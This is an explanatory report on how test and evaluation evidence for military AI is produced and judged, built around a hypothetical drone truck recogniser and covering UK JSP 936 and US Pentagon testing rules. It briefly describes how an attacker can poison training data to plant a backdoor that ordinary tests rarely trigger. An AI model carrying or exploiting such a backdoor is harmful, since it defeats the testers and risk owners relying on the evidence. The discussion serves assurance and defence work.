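# Test, evaluation, verification and validation evidence for AI in defence and safety-critical use

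## What test evidence is, and why AI makes it harder to produce

Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) covers the activities that produce and judge evidence about a system. Engineers did this work for aircraft, weapons and medical equipment long before artificial intelligence (AI) became common. Someone has to decide whether people may rely on the system, and TEVV gives that person grounds for the decision. The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) guidance *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, updated in January 2026, describes the work as the "disciplined collection and analysis of evidence" about how systems behave and perform.

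Armed forces and safety regulators now ask for the same kind of evidence about AI. Many of their rules require this evidence but don't specify what form it should take, how much is enough or who decides. This section begins with what test evidence can and cannot support, to explain why those gaps matter.

The example throughout is a hypothetical small drone that an army wants to use for reconnaissance. It carries a camera and a vehicle recogniser, a machine-learning model that marks each truck in the picture and sends the truck's position to an operator.

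### The four terms and the people behind them

Testing is measurement by a fixed, repeatable procedure. For example, a test team might fly a drone over 300 trucks and count how many its recogniser marks. Evaluation means making a judgement from such results, in this case by considering the count alongside the false alarms, simulator runs and operators' complaints. Verification means showing that a system meets its stated requirements. If the contract requires the recogniser to mark 99 out of 100 trucks from a height of 200 metres in daylight, the verifier checks the results against that requirement. Validation means showing that the system meets its users' needs in its real setting. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), from the MOD's research laboratory, Dstl, summarises verification as "did we build the thing right?" and validation as "did we build the right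 thing?" A recogniser can pass verification and fail validation, for instance because the contract didn't mention camouflage nets.

Official sources differ on how the four terms fit together. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a standard by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes evaluation the umbrella term. Verification and validation are evaluations with a particular goal, and testing is one method among many. Dstl instead pairs tests with verification and evaluations with validation. NIST still listed its text as a draft outline at the end of July 2026, so no standard from this project yet settles how the terms relate. Machine-learning developers also use "validation data" to mean the examples on which they check a model during training, which may have little to do with what users need.

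*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates testing, which generates data, from evaluation, which applies judgement to the data, and both from the decision to field a system. An authority outside the test organisation usually makes that decision and also weighs operational need, cost and schedule. For the drone, the manufacturer and a government test team would produce the evidence, evaluators would judge it, and a risk owner, the named person who accepts the remaining risk of using the system, would decide whether to field it. The documents, data and arguments that reach the risk owner make up the evidence pack.

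How much evidence the pack needs depends on the decision. A single trial flight over an empty range needs far less than issuing the drone to every reconnaissance unit for ten years. Dstl ties the level of assurance to the likelihood and consequences of failure, and to how many systems people will use and for how long. It also concedes that nobody has yet established how much is enough. Srivastava (2026) proposes a method, *R-BED*, for linking evidence to deployment decisions, and adds that even complete test results do not settle whether to deploy a system or how long to trust the results.

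### The assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a claim about a system holds in a stated setting. When the claim is about safety, engineers call it a safety case. It has three parts: the claim, the evidence, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. A very short one for the drone, with its setting and one possible objection, could read:

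- Claim: the recogniser misses fewer than 1 truck in 100.
- Setting: daylight and clear weather, 100 to 300 metres above open farmland.
- Evidence: in 299 separate passes, each over a different truck, it missed none.
- Argument: the passes were independent and typical of the setting, so a recogniser with a miss rate of 1% or more would have had at most a 5% chance of this result.
- Defeater: every truck came from the same depot and had the same paint.

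A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, or the evidence for it, might be wrong. Here, one defeater is that the model may have learned to recognise the paint. An honest case includes such doubts and answers them. Dstl advises teams to look for them, because a team that finds no negative evidence has probably not looked hard enough.

The argument is the easiest part to neglect. A supplier can hand over a claim and many test results without explaining how the results support the claim, and the reader may never notice. Richard and colleagues regard this as the main weakness of assurance for AI agents, because the test results then meet the process requirements without justifying any conclusion about the system in service.

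Real cases can contain hundreds of linked claims, so engineers often draw them as diagrams, commonly in one of two notations. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), rectangles contain claims, which are called goals, parallelograms contain the reasoning that divides a goal into smaller ones, and circles contain evidence. Further symbols show context and assumptions. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) uses the three elements in its name. The drone case could be drawn in either notation.

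### What machine learning changes

In conventional software, engineers break each requirement into smaller, more exact ones until each piece corresponds to particular lines of code. If a programmer had written the truck recogniser by hand, a reviewer could find the line that rejects any object shorter than five metres, test it, and trace it back to the requirement behind it. A machine-learning model has no such line, because developers give it thousands of labelled pictures and a training process adjusts its internal numbers, or parameters, until its answers match the labels. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) notes that computer-vision models can have as many as hundreds of millions of parameters, which generally have no straightforward interpretation. Much of the requirement is now expressed through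 the training pictures, and only imprecisely. This loss of traceability, which the UK's defence AI policy JSP 936 also addresses, means engineers can no longer build up evidence from small tests to the whole system as they used to.

Some of the requirement also moves into the objective function, the formula that scores the model's answers during training. The Department of Defense gives the example of a chemical-agent detector. If the contract rewards only the detection of attacks, training will penalise missed attacks heavily and false alarms hardly at all, and the detector may sound so often that troops cannot use it. It would still meet its specification, and a tester who read only the code would find nothing wrong.

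Training data can also change a model's behaviour without anyone editing the program. Testers call one such fault "giraffing", in which a model that saw too many giraffes in training reports giraffes in pictures that contain none. An attacker can also alter a small amount of training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden response that appears only in very specific circumstances, so ordinary tests are unlikely to trigger it.

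Performance also varies across the operational design domain (ODD), a term from driverless cars for the conditions in which a system is designed and approved to work. For the drone, the ODD would cover height, light, weather, terrain and types of truck. Traditional machines also vary across their conditions, but mostly in ways that engineers can predict. An aircraft's behaviour generally changes smoothly with speed, and engineers know from physics to expect abrupt changes near the speed of sound. A trained model may give very different answers to two nearly identical pictures, and its failures can be scattered throughout the ODD rather than concentrated at the edges. Standard statistical test plans measure performance at chosen points and rely on it changing smoothly between them. The Department of Defense warns that such plans tend to overestimate how predictable these systems are, and advises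 testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately.

A commander who knows only a system's average accuracy may have a poor idea of how it will perform in particular conditions. According to Pentagon data, Maven, the US military's targeting and intelligence system, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time on average, compared with 84% for human analysts, but less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Bloomberg published these figures in 2024, and Air Force Times repeated them in 2026. They are old and second-hand, and the current system may do better.

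Finally, updates can undo earlier results. Suppose the drone misses trucks in snow, and the developers retrain it with winter pictures. The new model may do better in snow but worse in the desert, and the earlier desert trials were run on the old model. Dstl recommends new tests after any change to the data, the algorithm or the hardware. Hardware matters because the small computer on a drone may store numbers less precisely than the large machines used in training. Testers therefore rerun old tests after each change, which is called regression testing, but they may be unable to keep up with a model that changes every week. Srivastava proposes attaching to each piece of evidence the exact configuration it describes, an expiry date and a list of what it depends on, so that a change invalidates only the evidence that depends on what changed. Nobody has yet shown that this works in practice,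 and it would be hard to apply to the model itself, since retraining can change its behaviour in almost any situation.

### Six kinds of evidence

Data records come first because everything else depends on them. A data card is a short document that describes where a dataset came from, why and when someone collected it, how the developers processed it, and its known limits. The drone's data card could show that only 40 of the 20,000 training pictures contain snow, but not what the model learned from the rest. The labels also need checking. One way is to have several people label the same pictures and compare their answers, though this costs more.

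Model tests run the trained model on pictures it has never seen. Developers commonly set aside 10 to 30% of their data for this, and a careful buyer also withholds verification data from the developers and gives it to a separate team. Such tests are cheap and repeatable, and they give exact rates, but the choice of rate matters. The Department of Defense points out that a program which always predicts "no terrorist attack" would be right 99.99999% of the time and useless. For the drone, a tester would want at least the share of real trucks that the model finds (recall) and the share of its reports that really are trucks (precision). These rates don't measure how the whole drone performs with a vibrating camera and a tired operator, and they can't be assumed to hold for pictures unlike those in the test set.

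Simulation lets a team run thousands of cases, including ones too dangerous or too rare to stage. But an AI model may react to fine image details that people never notice, and if the simulator renders those details wrongly, the model may fail in the simulator and work in the field, or the reverse. The team therefore has to check the simulator against live trials, which usually cover only a small part of the simulated cases.

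Field trials test the real system with real trucks, weather and users, so they come closest to validation. They are also slow and expensive, and for some purposes impossible. The MOD notes that surveillance satellites can watch trials from above, that no range can usefully reproduce advanced enemy systems, and that routine live tests on several connected systems at once are prohibitively expensive. A team may get a few dozen flights in one season at one site.

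Formal proof uses mathematics to show that a stated property holds for every input in a defined range, which no amount of sampling can do. It could establish that brightening a particular picture by up to 2% never causes the model to miss the truck. But engineers have to state the property exactly, and nobody can define in pixels what a truck looks like. Proof also becomes harder as networks grow. The Department of Defense cites a 2018 tool that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 artificial neurons, orders of magnitude smaller than a large language model, and NIST considers formal verification of large models "not generally achievable". Proof is more practical for the conventional code around a model, such as a monitor that withholds a report when the picture looks unlike the training data. Engineers who can place high confidence in that monitor need somewhat less confidence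 in the model.

Monitoring in use catches problems that the earlier work missed, especially drift, which is the loss of performance as conditions become less like the training data. Software can compare recent pictures with the training set and raise an alarm when the two diverge. However, this evidence arrives after the risk owner has accepted the risk, and collecting it requires recording equipment that the mission may not need. If the drone misses a truck, the error also goes unnoticed unless somebody reviews the images.

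### How many clean trials are enough

For model tests and field trials, part of the "how much" question has an exact answer. Let p be the highest failure rate that the risk owner will tolerate, and suppose the recogniser's true failure rate is exactly p. The probability that it succeeds on n independent trucks in a row is then (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, the probability of 100 successes in a row is about 37%, so such a run is only weak evidence that the true failure rate is below 1%.

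The tester wants that probability to be small, no more than 1 − C, where C is the confidence level. This gives the condition

(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(1 − C). Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the sign:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

With a 1% limit and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 298.07, so the team needs 299 successes and no failures. For small p at 95% confidence, the formula is roughly 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three.

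| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials, 90% confidence | Clean trials, 95% confidence | Clean trials, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The 95% confidence level means that a recogniser with a miss rate of 1% or worse has at most a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 299 trials. A pass does not make it 95% likely that this particular recogniser is good enough, because that probability also depends on what the assessor knew about it beforehand.

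Zero-failure testing is an old method in mechanical and electrical engineering, where each run may be very expensive. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024), which applies the method to models that answer yes or no, cites an example in which 14 runs are enough to show 90% reliability with 90% confidence. The formula above gives 22, so the shorter test must rest on some assumption beyond independent runs with the same chance of failure. A risk owner who is given a surprisingly small number of runs should ask what extra assumption justifies it.

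The test also often fails good systems. A recogniser that misses 1 truck in 200, half the rate the requirement allows, has only a 22% chance of 299 straight successes. One that misses 1 in 1,000 still fails about a quarter of the time. A team can plan to allow one miss, but it then needs 473 trials to reach the same conclusion, and it has to set that rule before testing starts. If it retrains the model after a miss, the count should go back to zero, because the earlier successes belong to a different model. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) sets the number of trials to limit both the risk of passing a bad system and the risk of failing a good one.

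Testing alone soon becomes impractical as the required failure rate falls. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) estimates that showing a failure rate of one in a billion takes about 3 billion runs without a failure. Proof can reduce that number. If mathematicians can rule out failure for all but a thousandth of the inputs, weighted by how often they occur, the remaining thousandth needs a failure rate of only one in a million, which takes about 3 million failure-free runs drawn from that part to show. Such proofs are feasible for ordinary programs but mostly not for large trained models.

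This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent, and with AI they often are not. A drone that circles one truck for ten seconds at 30 frames a second records 300 pictures, more than the 299 needed, but they all show the same truck in the same light against the same field. If the model finds the truck in the first frame, it will probably find it in the rest. Under a standard correction from survey statistics, if frames from the same flight have a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 pictures from ten such flights carry about as much information as 20 independent ones. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), on laser-based object detection, therefore requires the tester to define the independent unit, which may be a frame or a whole recorded sequence. It also requires the minimum number of units for each condition separately. If the drone's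 ODD divides into twelve combinations of weather and terrain, and the risk owner wants the 1% limit shown in each, the test needs 3,588 trucks instead of 299.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons why failures cluster. A vehicle can drive into conditions that its software handles badly and stay in them for a while, or a first error can corrupt the software's internal state and make another more likely. They then calculate the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with what an assessor believed before the test, including any doubt about whether the test results are independent. Assuming independence is safe in some cases and too optimistic in others. In some scenarios, a flawless record justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures, because a long clean run could also occur if successes tended to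 follow one another, whereas a few scattered failures suggest that they do not. Salako and Zhao also find that an assessor who starts with too little confidence in a system gains nothing from testing it, since good results will eventually lower that confidence further. The data records and development history from before the trials therefore matter to the statistical analysis too.

The other assumption is that the trials resemble real use. The formula applies only to the mix of conditions the trials came from. Suppose the recogniser never fails in sunshine but misses 30% of trucks in fog, and a fifth of its missions are in fog. Its true miss rate is 6%, yet it will pass any number of trials on sunny days. One remedy, which *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* proposes, is to model how often each condition in the ODD occurs and draw test cases at random in those proportions.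 However, a team's existing test cases often follow some other pattern. The model of the ODD is also an assumption, and for a future war it is partly guesswork.

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Defense One, 2021) describes a US Air Force test of an experimental target recogniser. The program did well on images of a single missile taken from an oblique angle. When testers gave it images of several missiles taken from almost directly overhead, its accuracy was about 25%, according to Major General Daniel Simpson. The program's confidence rating was 90%, so an operator who relied on that rating would have had no warning of the errors.

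## The UK's JSP 936: a duty to show evidence in no set form

If the British Army were buying the drone, its project team would have to follow the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). A Joint Service Publication (JSP) is a policy document for the whole ministry, including the armed forces. Part 1 of JSP 936 (current version November 2024) is the directive, and Part 2 is guidance. The directive covers most AI that the ministry develops or buys for a specific defence need, including language models in personnel departments. The first example on its list is object recognition for reconnaissance, so the truck recogniser is covered.

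In JSP 936, "must" marks a compulsory requirement, and "should" marks good practice that a team has to consider and apply as far as possible in its own context. The ministry made most of the testing compulsory, but only recommended that teams explain why the testing was enough.

### What a project team has to show

A team must produce three separate data sets. The training data shapes the model, the developers use the test data to judge when they have trained it enough, and a separate team uses the verification data to check the result. The Ministry of Defence adds that teams should collect the verification data separately where possible, and that it should include cases inside, on and beyond the boundary of the ODD. For the drone, the team might collect verification pictures at another base in another month. A team may instead divide one collection into three, which is cheaper, but it should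 then check that each part resembles the whole. If every truck in the collection came from the same depot and had the same paint, this check wouldn't reveal the fault, because all three parts would share it.

The team must also record where the data came from and keep it under version control, so that a later reader can tell which data produced which model. The data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Completeness and balance can conflict, because a complete set reflects how often each condition occurs in the real world, while a balanced one may contain extra examples of rare cases so that the model learns them. Extra snow pictures may improve the recogniser, but if the verification data contains the same excess, the measured miss rate won't match the rate users experience unless the team corrects for the excess.

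Paragraphs 170 and 171 require verification and validation to cover the whole ODD, including its boundary conditions and realistic edge cases, and require the team to demonstrate safe behaviour outside it. The short assurance case in the previous section covered daylight and clear weather, 100 to 300 metres above open farmland. Its 299 passes would need to include some at both height limits and some near dusk. The team would also have to fly in fog or over a town and show that the recogniser responds safely, such as by withholding its report and warning the operator. If any results came from a simulator or a different computer, the team must analyse how that environment differs from the operational one.

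After an update, the team must test both old and new behaviours. One reason is catastrophic forgetting, where retraining makes a system worse at something it could already do. For example, a drone retrained for snow may get worse in the desert. The directive doesn't specify how many of the old tests the team has to repeat.

Once the drone is in service, the army must monitor whether conditions remain inside the ODD and whether performance remains acceptable. It must do both at an "appropriate" rate. One unit could review a sample of pictures every week and another once a year, and each could call its rate appropriate. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, a brief from the US think tank CSIS, points out that this requirement does not yet translate into concrete contract terms. If a contract doesn't mention monitoring, the supplier may have no duty to record the data that the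 army needs for it.

The main evidence requirements divide as follows:

| Subject | The team must | The team should |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Keep training, test and verification data separate; record their origin; control versions | Collect verification data separately where possible; show that data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate |
| Targets | Define performance targets and show that the AI meets them, with confidence that matches the risk | State how it will check each requirement and what result is acceptable |
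| Conditions | Demonstrate performance across the ODD and at its boundaries, and safe behaviour outside it | Draw verification data from the full breadth of the ODD |
| Updates | Test existing and new behaviours | Make sure that it understands and manages any change in risk |
| Use | Monitor conditions and performance at an appropriate rate | Have an expert check outputs that support important or risky decisions |
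| Sufficiency of testing | No separate requirement | Provide evidence that the testing was enough, such as how much of the ODD it covered |

Paragraph 173, the sufficiency clause, is the closest the directive comes to requiring an assurance case for the tests, but it is only a "should". A team that flew the drone once in each corner of its ODD could argue that it had demonstrated performance across the ODD. Under paragraph 6, risk owners must judge whether the evidence is adequate, but the team is only advised to supply the argument that judgement needs. A confident risk owner can refuse to sign until the team provides the argument, but an inexperienced one may not know to ask for it. Richard and colleagues' warning about results without an argument applies in that case.

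When a supplier builds on third-party software, tools or data, the contracting team must require "compelling arguments" that these components have not undermined confidence in the resulting AI. Oddly, the ministry only recommends such an argument for the tests of the finished system.

### What the ministry leaves open

The directive gives no figure for how much evidence is enough. The Ministry of Defence says it will not provide a dependability scale, which would rank systems by how far users can rely on them. Confidence must be "commensurate with the reliance placed upon it". The zero-failure formula requires a maximum failure rate and a confidence level, and the ministry has set neither. One risk owner could therefore ask for 299 clean trials and another for 4,603, and both could defend their choice as commensurate.

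Paragraph 77 suggests one possible way to set a numerical target. Where AI replaces an existing method that performs acceptably, the team may aim to show that the new system is "globally at least equivalent", meaning at least as good overall. Suppose soldiers with binoculars miss 1 truck in 20. To rule out a miss rate of 5% or more at 95% confidence, the recogniser must complete 59 trials without a miss, which a small trials team could run in a few weeks. But someone must first measure how well the soldiers do in the same conditions, and an overall comparison can hide that the recogniser does better than them in sunshine but much worse in fog.

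The form of the evidence is just as open. The ministry does not require or favour any one lifecycle, the sequence of stages from planning to disposal, so it cannot tie particular documents to particular stages. Teams should keep documentation in line with existing software policy for their field. Every model for real-world use must come with the information people need to use it with an understanding of its risks, which should include its assumptions and known weaknesses. The public text has no template for this information. One team could send its risk owner a long assurance case with separate results for each kind of weather, while another could send a dozen slides with an average. If both teams had run test flights across the ODD, the risk owner would have little basis in the directive for rejecting the slides and would have to rely on a personal judgement that they were inadequate.

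According to the cover note of November 2024, the ministry had preliminary material available internally, including a template model card, sets of assurance questions and a framework for managing ethical risk. The Defence AI Centre has since published an *AI Practitioner's Handbook*, which the law firm Burges Salmon describes as an important indication of how the ministry expects suppliers to provide evidence about their AI.

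The ministry is more exact about who approves each use of AI. Each use must have an ethical risk rating, which determines the level of approval. Decisions on minor and moderate risks stay within the organisation concerned, those on major risks go to defence-wide oversight, and those on severe or critical risks go to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally to ministers. The approval level should depend on residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. A team that overestimates its safeguards will therefore tend to send the decision to somebody less senior. Checking the team's estimate requires test evidence, but the directive doesn't specify the form or amount of that evidence.

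The ministry accepts that some AI applications may be unable to meet all the compulsory requirements, and allows a team to tailor the rules if it assesses and manages the additional risk. The cover note describes the directive as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. This is a sensible way to introduce a demanding policy, but it makes compliance hard to check from outside, since a project with incomplete evidence but a plan to comply may be following the policy correctly. If the problems of assuring a system present too much risk, however, the ministry must not adopt AI for that purpose.

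Outside defence, *Beyond accuracy* (2026) found that UK and EU requirements for AI in public services also call for testing but leave the choice of measures and thresholds largely to providers and public bodies.

### Safety standards and military aviation

For safety-related systems, JSP 936 adds to older rules that give the evidence more structure. The ministry names as its primary software standard Defence Standard 00-055, which covers the safety of programmable elements (parts of a system whose behaviour depends on software or similar logic). Defence Standard 00-056 covers safety management for the whole system. Teams must demonstrate compliance with both where appropriate, and must include any AI-specific safety risks in the wider safety case.

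These standards fill only part of the gap. The Ministry of Defence acknowledges that, within AI, Defence Standard 00-055 currently addresses only machine learning, so other techniques may need additional rules. The standards also concern safety, and much of what an army wants from AI is not obviously a safety matter. If a drone misses a truck, for example, the miss may be a safety problem or only a failed mission, depending on what the truck does next and on how the team draws the boundary of its safety case. If the team treats it as a mission failure, the evidence about the recogniser may fall outside the safety case.

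The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates the safety of UK military flying, tries to be more exact in its guidance notice *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025). The notice applies to safety-related AI that can influence an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. The truck recogniser would probably fall outside this scope because it only sends positions to an operator, but it would be covered if the army let it steer the drone towards the trucks it found.

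The authority considers AI conceptually like any other technology, in that approval depends on enough evidence of the right type. It says the loss of traceability in machine learning can leave risks that are hard to quantify in a safety case. It concludes that it cannot yet prescribe a solution to this "without architectural mitigation".

Architectural mitigation means designing the rest of the system so that less depends on the AI. In the steering example, engineers could add a monitor, written as ordinary software, that takes control whenever the recogniser would steer the drone below 100 metres or outside a permitted area. The case for safe flight then rests mainly on the monitor, which engineers can verify in the usual way. This works only for hazards that engineers can express as a rule. A height limit would not stop the drone from following a civilian lorry.

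The Military Aviation Authority also recommends that early applications use models that stay fixed after training. A system that keeps adjusting itself in flight would bring "significant certification challenges", since its behaviour could change from what testers had measured.

The authority settles the form of the evidence project by project. For a certified aircraft, the applicant should propose an approach in a document called a Military Certification Review Item and get the authority's agreement. For drones without certification, the level of scrutiny depends partly on the risk to other people's lives, and the authority recommends early contact to agree an approach. Its suggested starting points include guidance from the European civil regulator and a method from the University of York.

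This gives an aircraft team an independent body that can agree before the trials what the team will need to show, which JSP 936 alone does not provide. But each agreement covers only one project, and the notice does not mention publishing the agreements. A second team with a similar drone may therefore have to negotiate from the beginning, and an outsider cannot see whether the two teams met the same standard.

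If a team cannot show compliance because no suitable AI standard exists or the AI is too unpredictable, the authority applies general principles instead. The team gathers evidence through trials, tests and analysis, and keeps looking for counter-evidence once the system is in service. The authority adds that testing every foreseeable condition is infeasible and no substitute for development assurance, which is evidence about how the team built the system. A team with a long record of safe flights would therefore still have to explain where its training images came from.

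### How the directive has worked in practice

JSP 936 requires each major defence organisation to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer and submit an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by evidence that an auditor could check. The Ministry of Defence's own *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the main public account of the first year, summarises these officers' first statements. Seventeen organisations had nominated an officer, including the Army, the Royal Navy and the UK Hydrographic Office.

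The officers make sure that their organisation has suitable processes and ways to escalate concerns, but they do not test or certify systems. A satisfactory statement from the Army would therefore be little evidence of whether a particular recogniser finds trucks. The project team and the risk owner remain responsible for establishing that.

The ministry described its implementation of responsible AI as "at a formative stage". The most significant challenge across all the statements was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people. This shortage is especially serious because JSP 936 sets no format for the evidence. A less experienced reader can notice a missing section in a fixed form, but a risk owner under JSP 936 has to know what a good body of evidence would contain, or have an adviser who does.

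The officers also found that work to turn high-level policy into usable guidance for specific applications was still under way. Organisations reported a pressing need for more consistent contract terms, and the ministry warned that work would be fragmented and duplicated without them. Contract terms affect evidence because they can determine whether the ministry has access to a supplier's training data. JSP 936 requires teams to assure and document the origin of all training and test data, but only recommends that contracts consider access to data and algorithms over the life of the system. A team that forgets to negotiate access may be unable to meet the requirement.

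Some evidence also supports the flexible approach. According to the Ministry of Defence, project teams and industry welcomed it, and some organisations had adapted a central assurance framework to their own work, which made it easier for delivery teams to apply. These are the ministry's own conclusions, based on statements by the officers responsible for the policy. The account doesn't give the number of systems that went through the process, or an example of a risk owner who rejected a system because the evidence was too weak. Without such cases, it's difficult to tell whether flexibility produced evidence that suited each system or just less evidence.

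In *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, published in June 2026, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow carried out a structured interpretive review of JSP 936 to find where a team would struggle to apply its requirements. They grouped the results into eight areas, including the adequacy of evidence and argument. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, a machine-written summary of the work, also lists evidence management, human-AI interaction and ethical considerations. According to this summary, Cockburn and Farrow regard JSP 936 as a foundation for governance that still needs better methods, more guidance and more capable organisations.

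An interpretive review depends on its reviewers' reading of the text. They can identify requirements that will be hard to meet, but not how often real projects fail to meet them or which of the eight difficulties is the most serious. Still, Cockburn and Farrow's conclusion from the requirements is similar to the ministry's own account, in which officers reported a lack of guidance and skilled people in their organisations.

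### Revisions since November 2024

The ministry does not appear to have replaced Part 1 by early December 2026. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, cites V1.1, dated 13 November 2024, as the British position. *AI in defence*, which the law firm Hogan Lovells wrote after March 2026, calls JSP 936 the main framework for responsible use. The ministry promised to review the directive at least every two years, so a review of this version was due in November 2026, though a review need not lead to a new text.

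At least some of Part 2 exists, but the public cannot read it. *Supporting Resources*, a page for a set of AI ethics cards developed with Dstl, calls it the "Defence AI Ethical Risk Assessment Toolkit" and advises readers to request access through their contact at the ministry or Dstl. A company without such a contact has to prepare its evidence from Part 1 and other public material. The title suggests that Part 2 concerns ethical risk more than the layout of test results, so a supplier who obtains it may still not find a template for an evidence pack.

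The Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a June letter to all staff from Defence Secretary John Healey and four senior military and civilian leaders, promised a new strategic approach to AI and a legal and ethical framework for its use. It did not mention JSP 936, so it is unclear whether the framework will replace the directive, sit above it or leave it unchanged. The ministry also promised to explore, with the government's AI Security Institute, ways to "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task". A common evaluation service could make results from different suppliers easier to compare, but it would still cover mainly the model. The drone team would need its own evidence about the camera, the operator and the weather.

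In October, *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) urged Andy Burnham's new government, in office since late August at the latest, to invest in safeguards such as mandatory testing and transparency about how the armed forces put AI into use. JSP 936 already requires much of this testing. It also requires the ministry to communicate evidence of ethical development and use as openly as security allows, but doesn't specify which test results, if any, the public should see.

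## The Pentagon's test rules, and what auditors found

A US Army team seeking the same drone would get far more detailed instructions than its British counterpart. The US Department of Defense, which the current administration also calls the Department of War, tells the team which data sets to keep separate, what kinds of metrics to report and which documents to include in its test plan. But it sets no pass mark, and its AI rules cover the plan in much more detail than the final report.

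Three binding documents matter most. Directive 3000.09 determines which autonomous weapons need extra review. Manual 5000.100 governs test plans for all kinds of equipment. Manual 5000.101 adds requirements for operational testing of AI, in which typical users try a system in realistic conditions. Guidebooks and frameworks offer advice.

### Extra review for autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 concerns weapons, so it would not cover a drone that only reports trucks. If the army added a warhead, the drone's category would depend on who chose the target. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), an autonomous weapon can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", whereas a semi-autonomous one can attack only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A drone sent against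 one column of trucks would be semi-autonomous, and a drone told to patrol a road and attack any truck would probably be autonomous. The definitions don't settle which category applies if the column scatters before the drone arrives and the drone hunts for each truck separately.

The directive does not ban any weapons, though many people believe it does. It only determines when a weapon needs an additional formal review before development, according to Lawfare, a US site on national security law. The directive also requires weapon systems to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". This phrase has no formal definition, and according to Just Security, US diplomats described it in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level depends on the circumstances. A tester cannot directly measure whether a system meets this requirement, so the project team would first have to turn it into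 something observable, such as whether operators notice in time to cancel the attack that a bus has been wrongly marked as a target.

The extra review may be rare. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told the trade publication Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need".

Policy alone can also keep a weapon out of the autonomous category. Just Security cites Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each target. If an army dropped that rule, the same drone would become an autonomous weapon without any change to its code. Earlier trials, in which operators caught its mistakes, would be weak evidence of how it behaves without an operator.

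In mid-2026, the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. On 24 July, Just Security described this period as still running, so it had ended by late October. It is unclear whether the department has issued the update, so a weapons team in December 2026 needs to check which version applies.

### What the test strategy must contain

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers AI systems that the department buys through any of its standard routes. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, so it suits the truck recogniser. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI, so it provides no procedures for language models.

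The manual distinguishes four data sets. Developers train the model on the first and tune it on the second, which the manual calls validation data. Developers and testers share the third, which they use to measure the finished model. The fourth is the independent test set, which corresponds to the UK's verification data. It must have no examples in common with the other sets, and the developers never see it. It must also represent real operations and include examples unlike the training data, to show how the model performs in new conditions.

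The ban on common examples still allows near-identical images in both the training set and the independent set. Two frames of the same truck, filmed a second apart, count as different examples, so a team could put one in each set, which would inflate the recogniser's score. To prevent this, the team would have to keep all the footage from each flight, or preferably each site, in the same set, but the manual doesn't explicitly require that.

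The test and evaluation strategy, the main planning document, must contain:

- data cards, with details of how the team used and secured the data
- model cards, which describe the model's abilities, limits and performance
- metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall, with any others that the mission needs
- plans for simulation, and for checking that the simulator is realistic
- plans for evaluating safety and how well people work with the system
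- an account of how the system meets the department's ethical principles for AI
- the measures that testers will have to check again in service, and a monitoring plan.

These requirements would rule out some weak evidence that JSP 936 permits. The manual defines a model card as a document with benchmark results "in a variety of conditions", so a single average would not be enough. However, the manual is not entirely consistent about whether the cards are mandatory. The strategy must include them, but under a separate passage on data management, program managers are to develop them "as necessary". The manual also contains no template for the cards, so two suppliers could describe similar models under different headings.

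The Department of Defense also requires testers to define adequacy criteria for what counts as enough testing. One suggested measure compares the test data with the training data to see how varied the tests are. Another checks whether the test data contain the combinations of features that occur in real operations.

Suppose the drone's ODD has four kinds of weather, three kinds of terrain, three height bands and two levels of light. These make 72 combinations but only 53 pairs of conditions, such as fog with forest or town with dusk. A test set containing 50 of those pairs would have 94% pair coverage. But 12 well-chosen pictures could cover all 53 pairs, and a recogniser that misses one truck in five would still have about a 7% chance of finding the truck in all 12. Coverage measures how varied the tests are, so it doesn't replace the 299 clean trials needed to show a miss rate below 1%.

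The manual sets no miss rate, sample size or confidence level, so it omits roughly the same numbers as JSP 936. But it requires testers to "develop the rationale for system performance across the full space" of operating conditions. This is close to the argument in an assurance case, which the UK only recommends. The manual doesn't specify how to set out this rationale.

### The drone from plan to decision

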